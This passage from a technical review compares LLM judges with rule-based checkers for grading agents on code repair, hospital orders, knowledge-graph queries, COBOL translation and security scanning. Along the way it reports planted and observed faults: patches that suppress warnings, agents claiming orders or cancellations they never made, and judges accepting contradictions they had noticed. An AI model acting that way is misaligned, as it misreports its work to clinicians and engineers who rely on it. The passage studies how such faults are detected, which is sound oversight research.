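Shi and colleagues then ran the judge on a larger set. Google's repair agent had produced 1,000 patches, 20 for each of 50 bugs, and 504 of them passed the test that reproduced the bug. The judge rejected 219 of those (43.5%). Of the 50 bugs, 48 had at least one patch that passed the test, and 40 had at least one passing patch that the judge also accepted.

The researchers had a language model group the judge's reasons:

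- Breaking a specific requirement in the rubric accounted for 60.6% of rejections. Some of these patches may have fixed the bug in a way the rubric ruled out, such as managing memory by hand.
- Failing to address the root cause accounted for 26.6%, including patches that suppressed the sanitizer's warning.
- Leaving part of the problem unfixed accounted for 7.3%.
- Introducing a new problem accounted for 5.5%.

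Some of the rejections were mistakes. In five cases, the judge cited compilation errors in patches that had compiled and passed the test. The rubric had called for an updated header file (a file of shared declarations) and the dependencies needed for that update. The patches didn't use that header, so they didn't need the dependencies. A simple rule could prevent such errors by discarding any claim of a compilation failure when the compiler has accepted the code.

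Even with these mistakes, 219 is probably an undercount of the invalid patches, because the judge rejected 45% of the patches in the labelled sample and the human raters rejected 62%.

### Rubrics without a human editor

Gerek, Zahorulko and colleagues (2026), in *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents*, generated rubrics without a human editor or the developers' fix. An agent wrote each rubric after reading the issue and exploring the code as it stood before the fix. All it knew about the fix was how many lines it had changed, which determined the rubric's length. A judge then marked whether a patch met each criterion, and the patch's score was the weighted share of criteria it met. A rubric cost about 25 cents and each judgment half a cent.

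One study scored 7,291 patches from 15 systems on SWE-bench Verified and compared the scores with the test results. When one patch for an issue passed and another failed, the passing patch scored higher about 83% of the time. But 17.9% of the failing patches scored at least as high as the average passing patch, and 7.8% of the passing patches scored no higher than the average failing patch.

Some of the high-scoring failures may be good patches that a bad test rejected. OpenAI notes that tests from real projects can be too strict because developers wrote them to check one particular change. Gerek and colleagues cite an OpenAI audit of 138 difficult SWE-bench tasks, which found that 59.4% of them had serious problems in their tests or descriptions. As with Axe-Core and web pages, test results can't show whether a rubric catches the flaws that tests miss.

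The developers' own fixes scored 0.81 on average, but 9% scored below 0.5 and only 12% met every criterion. Some of the rubrics probably included criteria that a good fix doesn't need to meet, as Google's drafts did, though judge errors and faults in the merged fixes may also have lowered the scores. Writing a new rubric for the same issue changed the scores about four times as much as judging again with the old one.

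Cognition puts far more human work into its rubrics for FrontierCode, with maintainers spending over 40 hours on each task. Lu and colleagues explain that the task writer first tries to pass with a deliberately wrong or incomplete solution, then writes a correct solution that differs from the reference. If the wrong one passes or the correct one fails, the rubric needs repair. The writer also produces four solutions of varying quality to check that the scores spread out. This procedure exposes both lenient and excessive criteria, while Google's editors, who reviewed the drafts by reading them, mainly removed excessive ones. Shi and colleagues list testing rubrics on varied patches as future work. In FrontierCode, the LLM judge handles code quality, and tests and other programs check most of the rest. Cognition's announcement gives no separate error rate for the judge.

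### Filtering patches before engineers see them

Google's corrected rubrics require the developers' fix, so they can be used to compare repair systems on old bugs but not to screen patches for a new one. *Abstain and Validate* (Cambronero, Tufano and colleagues, 2025) describes a different Google system, which doesn't need the fix. A model reads the bug report and the original code of the files that the patch edits, then writes a specification of what a correct fix should do. The judge compares the patch with that specification.

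The researchers tried this on 174 bugs reported by people, using patches that had already passed the existing tests. A hidden test for each bug determined whether the patch was correct. The judge accepted 28% of the bad patches when it had the specification, compared with 64% when it didn't. The judge without the specification also read the agent's full working log, so the specification may not explain the whole difference.

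Even with the specification, only about 30% of the patches the judge accepted were good. The judge's confidence was more useful than its verdict. Without the judge, a patch shown to a developer had a 14% chance of being correct. Filtering by the verdict raised this to 16%. Keeping only the top tenth by confidence raised it to 29%, but left far fewer bugs with any patch to show.

When a test that reproduced the bug was available, the judge added nothing for data races, in which two parts of a program use the same data at once without coordination. Cambronero and colleagues suspect that many patches stop the race by adding a lock, which passes both the test and the judge, but hold the lock for longer than a Google developer would accept.

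Meta has used a judge in the same position in production. *Agentic Program Repair from Test Failures at Scale* (Maddila, Tait and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that starts work when a test fails in Meta's code. Once the agent's patch makes the test pass, a judge based on Meta's Llama models decides whether an engineer would find the patch acceptable. The judge's prompt contains ten examples of acceptable patches and ten of unacceptable ones, but no rubric for the particular bug. If the judge rejects the patch, the system discards it. Otherwise the patch goes through further automatic tests and then to an engineer.

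Meta's engineers labelled 244 of the agent's patches to test the judge:

| | Discarded by the judge | Passed on |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable (187) | 72 | 115 |
| Acceptable (57) | 11 | 46 |

In Maddila and colleagues' test, the judge caught only 39% of the unacceptable patches and discarded 19% of the acceptable ones, which raised the share of acceptable patches from 23% to 29%. They emphasise that 87% of the discarded patches were unacceptable, but discarding at random would have come close to that, because 77% of all the patches were unacceptable. In Google's test with corrected rubrics, the judge raised the share of valid patches from 38% to 65%, but that test used a different model, different bugs and criteria based on the real fix.

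From February to April 2025, Meta's agent sent engineers 1,589 patches. The engineers reviewed about 80% of them and merged 405, or 25.5% of the total. Maddila and colleagues attribute this result partly to the judge, but they report no comparison without it.

Not all the unmerged patches were bad. In a sample of 100 comments from engineers, 47 concerned tests that someone had already fixed or that failed only intermittently. The judge saw only the patch, so it could not detect either case. Meta added simple rules for these cases. The agent now runs the test first to confirm that it fails reliably, and the system holds back a patch if an engineer has already attached a fix. Another 19 comments described partly correct patches as useful starting points. A judge that can only accept or discard patches may discard these.

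## Clinical orders scored by rules and by judges

Like Meta's judge of patches, a judge of medical agents may have too little information to detect an error. These agents are language models that look up laboratory results and submit orders for drugs, tests and referrals in a hospital's electronic health record, then write a short answer for the clinician. An agent that never looked up a patient's potassium level can write the same answer as one that did.

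*Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (Ghafouri, 2026) tested how much a judge needs to see to catch errors like this one. It also ran two rule-based programs on the same 416 planted faults, so it can measure what judges add to rules.

### The tasks and the planted faults

*MedAgentBench* (Jiang, Black and colleagues, 2025) tests agents in a simulated medical record system built from the data of 100 de-identified patients. Two physicians wrote its 300 tasks. In one kind of task, the agent must check a patient's latest potassium level and, if it is below a threshold, order 10 milliequivalents of potassium for every 0.1 of the shortfall. With a threshold of 3.5, a patient whose level is 3.2 should get 30 milliequivalents.

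The benchmark's grader is a program that compares the agent's answers with reference answers and applies rules to the orders the agent submits. Ghafouri added a stricter checker that also examines the agent's steps. It has no reference answers, but it can read the full health record. Its rules cover the patient's identity, the laboratory results that must precede an order, the dose, the source of any reported value, and whether the agent submitted the orders it reported.

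Two open-weight models attempted the tasks, along with 15 extra ones about potassium and magnesium. Ghafouri kept 137 runs that had passed both programs and added 56 scripted runs, mainly for drug orders, where suitable agent runs were scarce. Each faulty copy of these 193 sound runs contains one fault:

| Fault | What changed in the copy | Copies |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong patient | A lookup or order uses another patient's number | 60 |
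| Wrong dose | The dose is ten times too high or too low | 18 |
| Wrong unit | The number stays the same but its unit changes | 60 |
| Ignored result | The agent orders when the result says not to, or the reverse | 60 |
| Skipped check | The laboratory lookup before an order is missing | 38 |
| Misreported value | The agent cites a value that contradicts the record | 60 |
| False completion | The order is missing, but the answer reports it as done | 60 |
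| Wrong code | The order has a valid code for a different test, drug or referral | 60 |

In one copy of the potassium task, the agent orders the right dose for the right patient without looking up the patient's potassium level. The grader passes this run because the order is correct. But the agent had no basis for the order, and an agent that routinely skipped this check would eventually give potassium to someone who didn't need it.

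About three quarters of the faults left the final answer unchanged.

### Paired discrimination

A judge that flags 60% of the faulty copies may have noticed the faults, or it may flag 60% of everything. To tell these apart, Ghafouri had each judge assess every faulty copy and its sound original separately, and then calculated the paired discrimination:

Δ = (*b*₁₀ − *b*₀₁) / *n*

Here *n* is the number of pairs, *b*₁₀ is the number in which the judge flagged only the faulty copy, and *b*₀₁ is the number in which it flagged only the original. The score is the share of faulty copies flagged minus the share of originals flagged. A judge that flags 60 of 100 faulty copies and 55 of their originals scores 0.05.

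This is Youden's J calculated on matched pairs. The matching matters because judges flag sound runs more often on some tasks than on others. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) showed this with simulated customer-support agents. One judge received only the customer's request and the agent's reply. It flagged 13 of 17 sound runs that ended in a full refund, but none of 50 sound runs that passed certain other cases to a human. A fault planted only in refund runs would therefore have a high detection rate even if the judge could not detect it. On four types of fault that left the reply unchanged, this judge's detection rates ranged from 34% to 76%. Its paired discrimination was zero for all four, because it received the same text for the faulty run and the original.

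A smaller model in the same study flagged 397 of 400 runs. It had a detection rate of 99% and a paired discrimination of −0.01.

### What each kind of evidence changed

Ghafouri tested six open-weight judges with between 8 and 120 billion parameters, giving them more of the run in each version of the test. These are the averages when the prompt asked the judges to examine each step:

| What the judge saw | Δ, answer unchanged | Δ, answer changed | Sound runs flagged |
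|---|---|---|---|
| Task and final answer | −0.01 | 0.00 | 54% |
| Tool calls as well | 0.46 | 0.16 | 39% |
| Record contents as well | 0.81 | 0.68 | 7% |
| The agent's reasoning as well | 0.81 | 0.59 | 6% |

Judges that saw only the final answer could not have detected faults that left it unchanged. They still flagged more than half of the sound runs, and 56% when the prompt asked for an overall assessment. They did no better on faults that did change the answer, because a wrong potassium level, for example, looks as plausible as the right one to a judge that can't look it up.

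Tool calls are the requests that the agent sent to the record system. They show whether the agent skipped a lookup or looked up the wrong patient, but not whether the patient's potassium was low. The judges could therefore see that the agent had ordered potassium but not whether the patient needed it, and they flagged 39% of the sound runs.

Giving the judges the contents of the record, rather than tool calls alone, raised paired discrimination across all faults by 0.39, to about 0.78. Most of that gain came from fewer false alarms on sound runs, since the published figures imply that the judges had already flagged roughly three quarters of the faulty copies from tool calls alone. Misreported values were the exception, because the judges could detect them only with the contents, which raised discrimination on those faults by 0.64, from about zero.

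Giving judges the agent's reasoning did not help overall, and it lowered discrimination on misreported values by 0.18. The cause is uncertain, but a judge that reads an agent's confident account of a false number may be less likely to check the number against the record. Some judges did check and passed the run anyway. Ghafouri reviewed 40 "safe" verdicts and found nine in which the judge had written that the reported value contradicted the record.

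Mohammadi found the same behaviour in the support agents' judge. When it saw every step and was told to check each one, it caught all the faults that left the reply unchanged and flagged none of 100 sound runs. But it missed 41 of 50 promises the agent invented, such as a claim to have cancelled a subscription that appears nowhere in the run. In 11 of those misses, the judge mentioned the invented sentence in its explanation and accepted it.

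Prompt wording mattered less in the clinical test. When the evidence was the same, the results from the overall question, the step-by-step instruction and a clinical safety checklist were within 0.10 of each other. Mohammadi found a larger effect from a narrower question. When the support agents' judge was given every step but told to assess only the reply, its discrimination on faults outside the reply fell from 1.00 to 0.69.

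### Which faults the rules and the judges missed

The next comparison uses the judges' verdicts on the full runs, including the reasoning. The figures are raw detection rates, and "majority" means the combined vote of the six judges:

| Fault | Grader | Checker | Average judge | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong patient | 100% | 100% | 98% | 100% |
| Wrong dose | 100% | 100% | 93% | 100% |
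| Wrong unit | 100% | 30% | 99% | 100% |
| Ignored result | 100% | 100% | 78% | 85% |
| Skipped check | 0% | 100% | 95% | 95% |
| Misreported value | 100% | 70% | 49% | 35% |
| False completion | 100% | 100% | 80% | 90% |
| Wrong code | 100% | 0% | 95% | 100% |
| All faults | 91% | 71% | 84% | 87% |

The grader caught every fault except the skipped checks, and the checker caught all of those, so the two programs together found all 416 faults without a judge. A hospital could not reproduce that result, because the grader needs a reference answer for each task and no such answers exist for new patients. The useful comparison is therefore between the checker and the judges, since neither needs reference answers.

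The checker's rules cover exactly the errors on which it scored perfectly, so those scores are less impressive than they look. It scored zero on wrong codes because no rule checks for them, but one might be easy to add. In Jiang and colleagues' published examples, the instructions for an order state the code to use, so a program could compare it with the code the agent submitted. If that rule worked every time, the checker's total would rise from 71% to 86%, almost level with the majority of judges.

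The judges flagged 95% of the copies with skipped checks, but they must also have flagged at least a fifth of the sound originals. Ghafouri puts their discrimination, the flag rate on flawed copies minus the rate on their originals, between 0.45 and 0.74 for missing steps and misused evidence. It was 0.83 to 0.93 for wrong patients, doses, units and codes. Missing steps were therefore harder to detect than wrong numbers, contrary to Ghafouri's prediction. Omissions were also harder to detect in the tests on class diagrams and clinical notes.

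Misreported values were the hardest faults for the judges to catch, and the majority vote caught fewer of them (35%) than the average judge did (49%). A vote helps when most judges are right about an item, but it discards correct verdicts held by a minority. Across all faults, if six judges each detected 84% independently, a majority of at least four would catch about 94%. The six judges here caught 87% by majority because they tended to miss the same faults. Their combined discrimination was about 0.85, compared with 0.81 for the best single judge.

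Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3 32B tied for best. The largest judge, gpt-oss 120B, detected more faults than either (96%), but it flagged 14% of the sound runs, compared with 3% for Gemma and 5% for Qwen. MedGemma 27B, a version of Gemma with additional medical training, scored 0.73, lower than the general model. It was also the only judge to miss any tenfold overdoses, passing four of the nine. This comparison covers only one pair of models, so it doesn't establish that medical training harms judges in general.

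### Combining the checker with the judges

Failing every run that either the checker or a majority of judges flags gives a detection rate of 97% (95% confidence interval 95% to 98%). The rate is 71% with the checker alone and 87% with the majority alone.

A simple calculation gives almost the same number. The checker misses 29% of the faults and the majority misses 13%. If their misses were independent, both would miss 0.29 × 0.13 = 0.038 of the faults, and together they would detect

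1 − 0.29 × 0.13 = 0.96

or 96%. The measured figure is slightly higher, though 96% lies well within the confidence interval.

Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000), in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, worked out when a combination should beat independence. Let *a* be the probability that one method misses a particular fault and *b* the probability that another method misses it. Both vary from fault to fault. If the methods work separately on each fault, the chance that both miss a randomly chosen one is

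E(*ab*) = E(*a*)E(*b*) + Cov(*a*, *b*)

where E is the average over faults. The covariance is positive if the two methods struggle with the same faults, and negative if each finds easy what the other finds hard. For two applications of one method, *a* and *b* are identical and the covariance becomes a variance, which can't be negative. Repeating a method therefore never beats the independent calculation, and does worse if any faults are harder than others. Two different methods can beat it.

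The clinical results fit this model. The checker had trouble with units, codes and misreported values, while the majority caught every wrong unit and code. They shared only one weakness, the 60 misreported values, of which the checker missed 30% and the majority 65%. If their misses were independent within that group, the share of all faults that both missed would be

(60/416) × 0.30 × 0.65 = 0.028

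which gives a detection rate of 97%, the figure that Ghafouri measured. Every fault that escaped the combination was a misreported value.

The 97% therefore depends on how many faults of each type the study planted. The combination caught only about four in five misreported values, but it caught every fault of the other seven types. A hospital whose agents mostly misquote laboratory results should expect a detection rate closer to four in five.

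Rules are also better than judges at enforcing prohibitions. *Claw-Eval* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) graded general-purpose agents on 300 tasks, using 125 rules about forbidden actions and an LLM judge for open-ended qualities. An attempt that included any forbidden action scored zero. A judge grading alone missed 44% of the safety violations that the combined grader found. The combined grader was the reference standard, however, so any violation that only the lone judge noticed would not have counted in its favor.

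### False alarms and other limits of the clinical study

Ghafouri gives no false-alarm rate for the combination. The checker could not have added any false alarms, because only runs that passed it could serve as sound originals. If the combined discrimination of 0.85 refers to the same majority vote of judges that detected 87% of the faults, that vote flagged only about 2% of the originals. This would be an excellent result, but only for runs the checker had already approved.

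A checker may behave differently on a real agent's runs than on scripted ones. Mohammadi tried adding a rule that required the support agents to take their steps in a set order. The rule caught all 50 faults of the type it was meant for and raised no false alarms on the scripted sound runs. On runs by a real agent, it flagged 27 of the 47 that the original checker had passed. Some of those 27 may have been faulty, but a rule that rejects more than half of an agent's apparently sound work is hard to use. The scripted runs did not reveal this problem. In the clinical study, most of the sound runs with drug orders were also scripted (32 of 34).

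Real faults also occur in different proportions from planted ones. Among 587 unaltered agent runs that the grader had accepted, the checker flagged nine (1.5%). In all nine, the agent had correctly placed no order but had not retrieved the result needed to justify that decision. When faults are this rare, even a good judge's warnings are unreliable. Ghafouri calculates that only 25% of the best judge's warnings would be correct if 1% of runs were faulty, and 63% if 5% were faulty.

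The severity ratings are the weakest part of the study. Written rules assigned each fault one of four levels of potential harm, and no clinician reviewed the results. Only 12 faults reached the highest level, nine of them wrong doses, which judges detect well anyway. The high share of wrong doses could explain why judges appeared better at catching the most dangerous errors.

### Ontologies as checkers

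Ghafouri wrote the clinical checker for MedAgentBench's tasks. In *What Does an Ontology Catch?*, Orzechowski, Tawfiq and Kosciolek (2026) tested rules that had already been written for another purpose. Their agents answered questions from knowledge graphs, databases that store facts as links between things, such as "Dublin is a city". Most of these graphs come with an ontology, a machine-readable description of the kinds of things in the graph and how they can be related. An ontology might include the rules that only people have birth dates and that no city is a person.

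The agent answers a question by writing a database query, and a program can check whether the query fits the ontology. Orzechowski and colleagues illustrate the possible outcomes with three questions about Dublin:

- Asked when Dublin was founded, the agent looks up the city's birth date. The checker flags this correctly, because cities don't have birth dates.
- Asked for Dublin's population, the agent writes a correct query. The checker flags it anyway, because the ontology's authors forgot to declare "population".
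- Asked who founded Dublin, the agent looks up everyone born there. People can be born in cities, so the checker passes a wrong answer.

The main test used UniProt, a large public database of proteins. Seven models answered 210 questions three times each, and 3,383 of their answers contained a query that the program could check. One ontology was the version that UniProt's own experts publish. A program derived another from patterns in the data. The study also included an LLM judge, which read the question, the query, the results and the answer. For the agents' answers, each model judged its own work. For planted faults, the judge was Claude Sonnet 5.5:

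| Checker | Agents' wrong answers caught | Agents' correct answers flagged | Planted faults caught | Correct queries flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag any empty result | 2.5% | 0.1% | 80.4% | 0.0% |
| Published ontology | 18.9% | 16.8% | 59.7% | 13.2% |
| Ontology derived from the data | 8.2% | 3.5% | 75.5% | 9.3% |
| LLM judge | 40.3% | 16.2% | 98.7% | 11.4% |

The published ontology was barely better than chance at detecting the agents' wrong answers. It flagged wrong and correct answers at nearly the same rate, so its Youden's J was only 0.02. The judge had about the same false-alarm rate but a Youden's J of 0.24. Only 17% of the ontology's flags were on wrong answers, compared with 15.5% if answers were flagged at random.

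Two annotators examined 32 of the published ontologies' false alarms, from four graphs, and agreed that 17 involved a term the ontology had never declared. Another 11 arose because the checker treated missing information as a violation. UniProt's ontology also contradicts UniProt's data in places. For example, it declares that one property holds decimal numbers, but all 139 of that property's values are integers. An ontology derived from the data largely avoids such conflicts, which helps explain its lower false-alarm rate. However, it caught fewer than one in ten of the agents' wrong answers.

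Neither ontology caught any of 245 planted changes that kept the query's form but altered its meaning, such as asking for the largest value when the question was about the smallest. The original and altered queries fit the ontology equally well. The judge could compare the query with the question, and it caught all 41 of the changes it was given.

Combining the two ontologies barely helped. The pair caught three more of the agents' wrong answers than the published ontology alone, but raised 28 more false alarms. This is an example of Littlewood and colleagues' positive covariance, since both ontologies check the types of things in a query but not whether the query matches the question. An ontology and a judge have less in common, so they might work better together, but the study did not combine them. Acting on the judge's flags was harmful in any case, because when agents retried the flagged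 answers, they fixed 40 wrong ones and spoiled 83 correct ones.

The gap between planted faults and real errors is a reason for caution about the clinical results too. The judge caught 98.7% of the planted faults but only 40.3% of the agents' own errors. Most of the planted faults made the query return nothing, which anyone can notice without an ontology or a judge, while nearly all the agents' wrong answers looked plausible. Some of the drop is due to weaker judge models. But when Sonnet judged its own answers to questions written by people, it still caught only 53% of the wrong ones on UniProt and 30% on Rhea, a database of chemical reactions. One possible reason is that a model that misreads a question when answering it may misread it again when judging the answer.

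## COBOL programs: giving the judge a rule checker's findings

Ghafouri ran the checker and judges separately on the clinical orders and combined only their verdicts. Fandina and colleagues at IBM instead put a rule checker's findings in a judge's prompt to see whether the judge would find more errors. They published the results in December 2025.

The programs were in COBOL, which dates from the late 1950s. *Quality Evaluation of COBOL to Java Code Transformation* (Froimovich, Gal and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that more than 200 billion lines of it are still in use. Few programmers now know the language, so companies want models to rewrite the old code in Java or as new COBOL. This is a big enough business that IBM's share price fell in February 2026 when investors considered whether customers might use Claude instead of IBM (IT Brew, 2026).

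### Errors that compile cleanly

A compiler catches many of the mistakes models make in COBOL. *COBOLAssist* (2026) lists unclosed blocks, misused built-in functions and type errors, among others. The errors that worried IBM's team are specific to how mainframe programs work, and a compiler may accept them.

Froimovich and colleagues print a short program that shows how such an error could arise. It writes a customer's record to a file and then checks whether the write succeeded:

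`If WS-RESP Not = DFHRESP(NORMAL)`

If the write fails, the program sets an error code, writes an error message and stops. A generated version without this check would still compile and would give the right results as long as every write succeeded. If a write failed, it would carry on as if it had saved the record.

The tests on class diagrams and clinical notes showed that judges are poor at noticing omissions. Froimovich and colleagues say that language models also often know too little about IBM's mainframe software to judge it well.

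Fandina and colleagues found that even judges IBM already used in production missed errors of this kind. Experts compared generated programs with the judges' verdicts and sorted the missed errors into six categories. The team then wrote a checker that recognises more than 30 problems by their patterns. A rule for the example above could flag a file operation with no status check after it. The checker examines each program first, and its findings go into the judge's prompt as hints about errors the judge might miss.

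The test used 100 programs and four judges. The judges found 45% to 63% of the errors without hints and 48% to 74% with them. The 74% comes from the best combination of judge and hint wording, so it is probably a little high. Fandina and colleagues also report that the hints made the judges' explanations richer and more accurate, while the checker's messages explain little.

### A total made of what the detectors found

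Nobody knew how many errors the 100 programs contained, so the researchers estimated the total as all the errors that either the checker or the unaided judge had found. An error that both missed is not in the total, so it doesn't count against either of them.

This can raise the percentages a great deal. Wu, Eykholt and colleagues (2026), in *The History Is the Detector*, provide an example in which the missing errors are known. They took an old version of wolfSSL, an encryption library, and located 64 vulnerabilities in it that the developers had later fixed. Five scanner configurations, two of them versions of the researchers' own system, found 43 of the 64 between them. If the researchers had used those 43 as the total, every scanner would have looked about one and a half times as good:

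| Scanner | Found | Share of all 64 | Share of the 43 found by any scanner |
|---|---|---|---|
| The researchers' system with gpt-5-mini | 33 | 52% | 77% |
| OpenAI's Codex scanner | 22 | 34% | 51% |
| Anthropic's scanner | 15 | 23% | 35% |
| Visa's scanner | 3 | 5% | 7% |

The COBOL study's error total is also biased against the judges, because the team wrote the checker's rules to catch errors that judges had missed. Those errors therefore make up an unusually large share of the total. The unaided judges' 45% to 63% overstates the share of all errors they found, because the total leaves out errors that both detectors missed, but it may understate how well judges do on a typical mix of errors. The published percentages can't be used to tell which effect is larger.

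Biologists estimate animal populations by catching some animals, marking and releasing them, and counting how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. Software engineers have used this method, capture-recapture, to estimate undiscovered faults since 1992, according to Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues (2004), in *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*. If two inspectors find *n*₁ and *n*₂ faults, with *m* in common, the simplest estimate of the total is

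*N* = *n*₁*n*₂ / *m*

Suppose a checker finds 50 errors and a judge finds 60, including 20 of the checker's. The judge found 40% of the checker's errors. If it finds the same share of all errors, its 60 findings are 40% of a total of 150. The checker and judge together found only 90 of these, so dividing the judge's 60 by 90 would overstate its share as 67%.

The formula assumes that the two detectors work independently, but IBM's checker uses rules that target the judges' weak points. The judge would therefore do worse on errors the checker finds than on others, and the estimate of 150 would be too high. In ordinary inspections, by contrast, the method tends to underestimate the remaining faults because software doesn't fully meet its assumptions, as Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam report in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*. *Quantitative evaluation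 of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* reports that no version of the method is accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors. A better total for the COBOL programs would come from experts reading a sample of them line by line, or from planting a known number of errors.

### The findings that disappeared

The hints also had a cost. Judges that received them found again only about 45% to 70% of the errors they had reported unaided.

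The overall percentages don't show this loss. For example, a judge might find 60 of 100 errors unaided, while only the checker finds the other 40. If the judge then reports 30 of the checker's 40 with hints, but only 39 of its own 60, its score rises from 60% to 69%. That net gain of nine errors comes from gaining 30 and losing 21. If the checker had also found some of the 39, they would have been in the hints too, and the judge would have lost an even larger share of the errors that only it had found.

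One explanation is that hints narrow the judge's attention. *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (2026) found that models that write code tend to follow an analyser's lead, and warns that the whole system then misses whatever the analyser misses.

A judge may also tend to write reports of a certain length, so that each hint it includes displaces something else. Results from *SWR-Bench* (2025), a test of models that review code changes, fit this idea. Gemini 2.5 Pro found 38% of the known issues in changes that contained one, 24% in changes with two, 16% in those with three and 12% in those with four. That is about half an issue per change whether there were two, three or four to find.

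But some findings would have disappeared without any hints, because a judge doesn't report the same things every time. If *p* is the chance that the judge reports a particular error in any one run, and the runs are independent, the expected share of one run's findings that reappear in the next is

E(*p*²) / E(*p*)

where E is the average over errors. If half the errors have a 90% chance and the other half a 30% chance, the judge finds 60% of them in each run, but only 75% of what it finds the first time reappears the second time.

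Wu and colleagues measured how much findings vary between runs by scanning the image library Pillow ten times with the same model, rules and settings. The number of problems reported was fairly stable, at 125 to 147 per run, but the problems themselves changed. Two runs shared about 79% of their findings, and only 56 of the 243 problems reported across the ten runs appeared in every run. In this system, rules first select places in the code, then the model decides whether each one is a bug. A judge that reads a whole program and makes its own list has more freedom, so its findings may vary more.

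For *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (Tal, Kloos and colleagues, 2026), the security company Snyk had five configurations of Claude make their own lists of vulnerabilities in ten small web applications, scanning each application five times. Of the 158 findings that Snyk's rule-based analyser had also made, 134 appeared in all five runs. Of the 161 other findings, 80 appeared in only one run. The published counts imply that one of these other findings had about a 54% chance of reappearing in a second run. This rate is lower partly because the researchers required the same file and line for these findings, but only the same type of vulnerability for those that matched the analyser.

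The judges' range of 45% to 70% is below the 79% in Wu and colleagues' test, but it includes the 54% for findings outside Snyk's reference set. Ordinary variation could therefore explain anywhere from a little to much of the loss.

Unstable findings may also be more likely to be false, in which case losing them matters less, but stability is a poor test of whether a finding is true. In one of Tal and colleagues' applications, all 25 model runs reported a database attack against a function that only printed its input. In another, all 25 reported a similar attack that was probably real and that Snyk's analyser had missed.

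### Controls that would separate the two explanations

The simplest control is to run each judge a second time without hints. If 80% of its first findings reappear without hints but only 60% reappear with them, the judge is losing more findings than it would in an ordinary rerun. If the rate is 60% in both cases, the hints cause no additional loss. But any change to a prompt can change the output, even if it adds no useful information. A third run could therefore replace the hints with true but uninformative notes of about the same length, such as a statement that the program closes its files correctly. If the judge loses as many findings with these notes as with real hints, the cause is the longer or different prompt. If it loses more with real hints, they are probably drawing its attention away from other errors.

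The researchers would also need to know how reliably they can tell whether two reports describe the same error. *The Elephant-Goldfish Model for software design review* (2026) describes a suitable check. In its main tests of a single reviewer, models matched the reviewer's findings to a list of planted defects. For each document, the models also received six sham defects, which nobody had planted. Any match with a sham is wrong, so these matches show how often the models give credit by mistake.

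In the Pillow test, a second run added about 32 new findings to the first run's 134 or so. A second unaided run of an IBM judge would probably also add errors to the total in the COBOL study, which would lower the first run's percentage. Even together, the ten Pillow runs reported only four of the 21 vulnerabilities in that version that became public later. The rules had never sent 16 of the other 17 to the model.

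### Hints compared with two separate reports

Merging the checker's report with the unaided judge's report covers 100% of the errors in IBM's total, because that total is defined as everything the two reports found. A judge given hints finds at most 74% of the same total. So when both separate reports are available, hints have to be justified by something other than coverage, such as better explanations, fewer duplicates or fewer false reports. The coverage figures don't include false reports, so a judge could raise its score by copying every hint.

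IBM had already run rules and judges separately on translations from COBOL to Java. In a worked example with three planted faults, the rules caught a wrong variable and a wrong setting in the command that stops the program. The judge caught only the third fault, a wrong type of error handler. It also reported a problem that did not exist and marked the faulty stop command as correct. A merged report would include all three faults, but also the judge's errors.

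Jaoua, Ben Sghaier and Sahraoui (2025), in *Combining Large Language Models with Static Analyzers for Code Review Generation*, compared the two approaches on 1,245 changes to Java programs, using two rule-based analysers and CodeLlama 7B, a small model they had trained on human code reviews. Putting the analysers' findings in the prompt made the model's comments more accurate, but joining the analysers' report to the model's separate report did not improve accuracy. When a larger model ranked the comments for coverage, 70% of those written with the findings in the prompt came in the top two of five places, while the joined reports mostly came third.

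The coverage result is odd, because a joined report contains everything in both originals. In one case, the analyser had correctly noted that the code never used a newly imported component, but the model's comment praised the import. The ranking model seems to have given less credit for a correct finding when the same report contradicted it, so its ranking reflects how good a report seemed overall, not how many errors it mentioned. One of the published examples resembles the loss at IBM. Without hints, the model pointed out that a new field duplicated an existing one. The published excerpt of its comment with hints repeats the analyser's complaint about a short variable name but doesn't mention the duplicate field.

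Hints helped much less in *SWR-Bench*. Adding full analyser reports to the prompt left the share of known issues that the models found at 20%, but raised the number of false reports per change from 1.9 to 6.2. Some of those reports may have described real problems, because the benchmark counts only issues that the human reviewers had raised. For errors in what the code does, as opposed to its style or organisation, the share found rose from 25% to 31%. General-purpose analysers report many things that reviewers don't care about, whereas IBM's experts wrote rules only for errors they had seen judges miss. Short, selective hints are probably more useful than a full analyser report, provided they are correct. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) tests the effect of incorrect hints.

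A model can combine reports into one rather than just paste them together. In *SWR-Bench*, Gemini 2.5 Flash reviewed each change ten times and then combined its reports. The share of known issues it found rose from 14% to 30%, and the published scores imply that its precision stayed at about 17%. The same step could combine a checker's report with an unaided judge's. A team that also wants the better explanations could save the judge's unaided report first, run the judge again with hints, and keep every finding from the first report unless someone has a reason to reject it. This takes one more model call per program and prevents the hints from removing earlier findings.

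## C and C++ security audits: when the tool's evidence is wrong

IBM's judges found more errors when given a checker's hints, but checkers can be wrong. Those that search for security holes are wrong especially often. They use static analysis, which means examining code without running it. In *Sifting the Noise*, Xiong and Zhang (2026) ran four such tools on 2,740 small Java programs. Of the 1,325 safe programs, 1,303 triggered an alarm from at least one tool.

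One of these programs stores the user's input under one key of a table and a fixed text under another, then uses the fixed text in a system command. Two of the tools wrongly warned that an attacker could inject a command, because their analysis tracks whether user input went into the table but not which key it was stored under.

A language model alone misses more weaknesses than a rule-based analyser does. *IntelliSA* (Mei and Fu, 2026) tested a rule-based analyser on 80 server configuration scripts. The analyser found 94% of the security weaknesses, but only 42% of its reports were correct. Claude 4, with the same rules in its prompt, found 62% of the weaknesses, and 50% of its reports were correct. Many systems therefore combine the two, and the model has to decide how much to rely on the analyser's reports.

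The analyser's claims can be alarms or assurances. Suppose a program reads an item from a list, using a position that the user supplies. An alarm is a report that nothing checks whether the position is valid, and an assurance is a report that something does. A false alarm wastes an engineer's time, while a false assurance can hide a vulnerability. (In this section, "false alarm" usually means a mistaken claim by the tool and not a mistaken verdict by the judge.)

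### Six sets of notes

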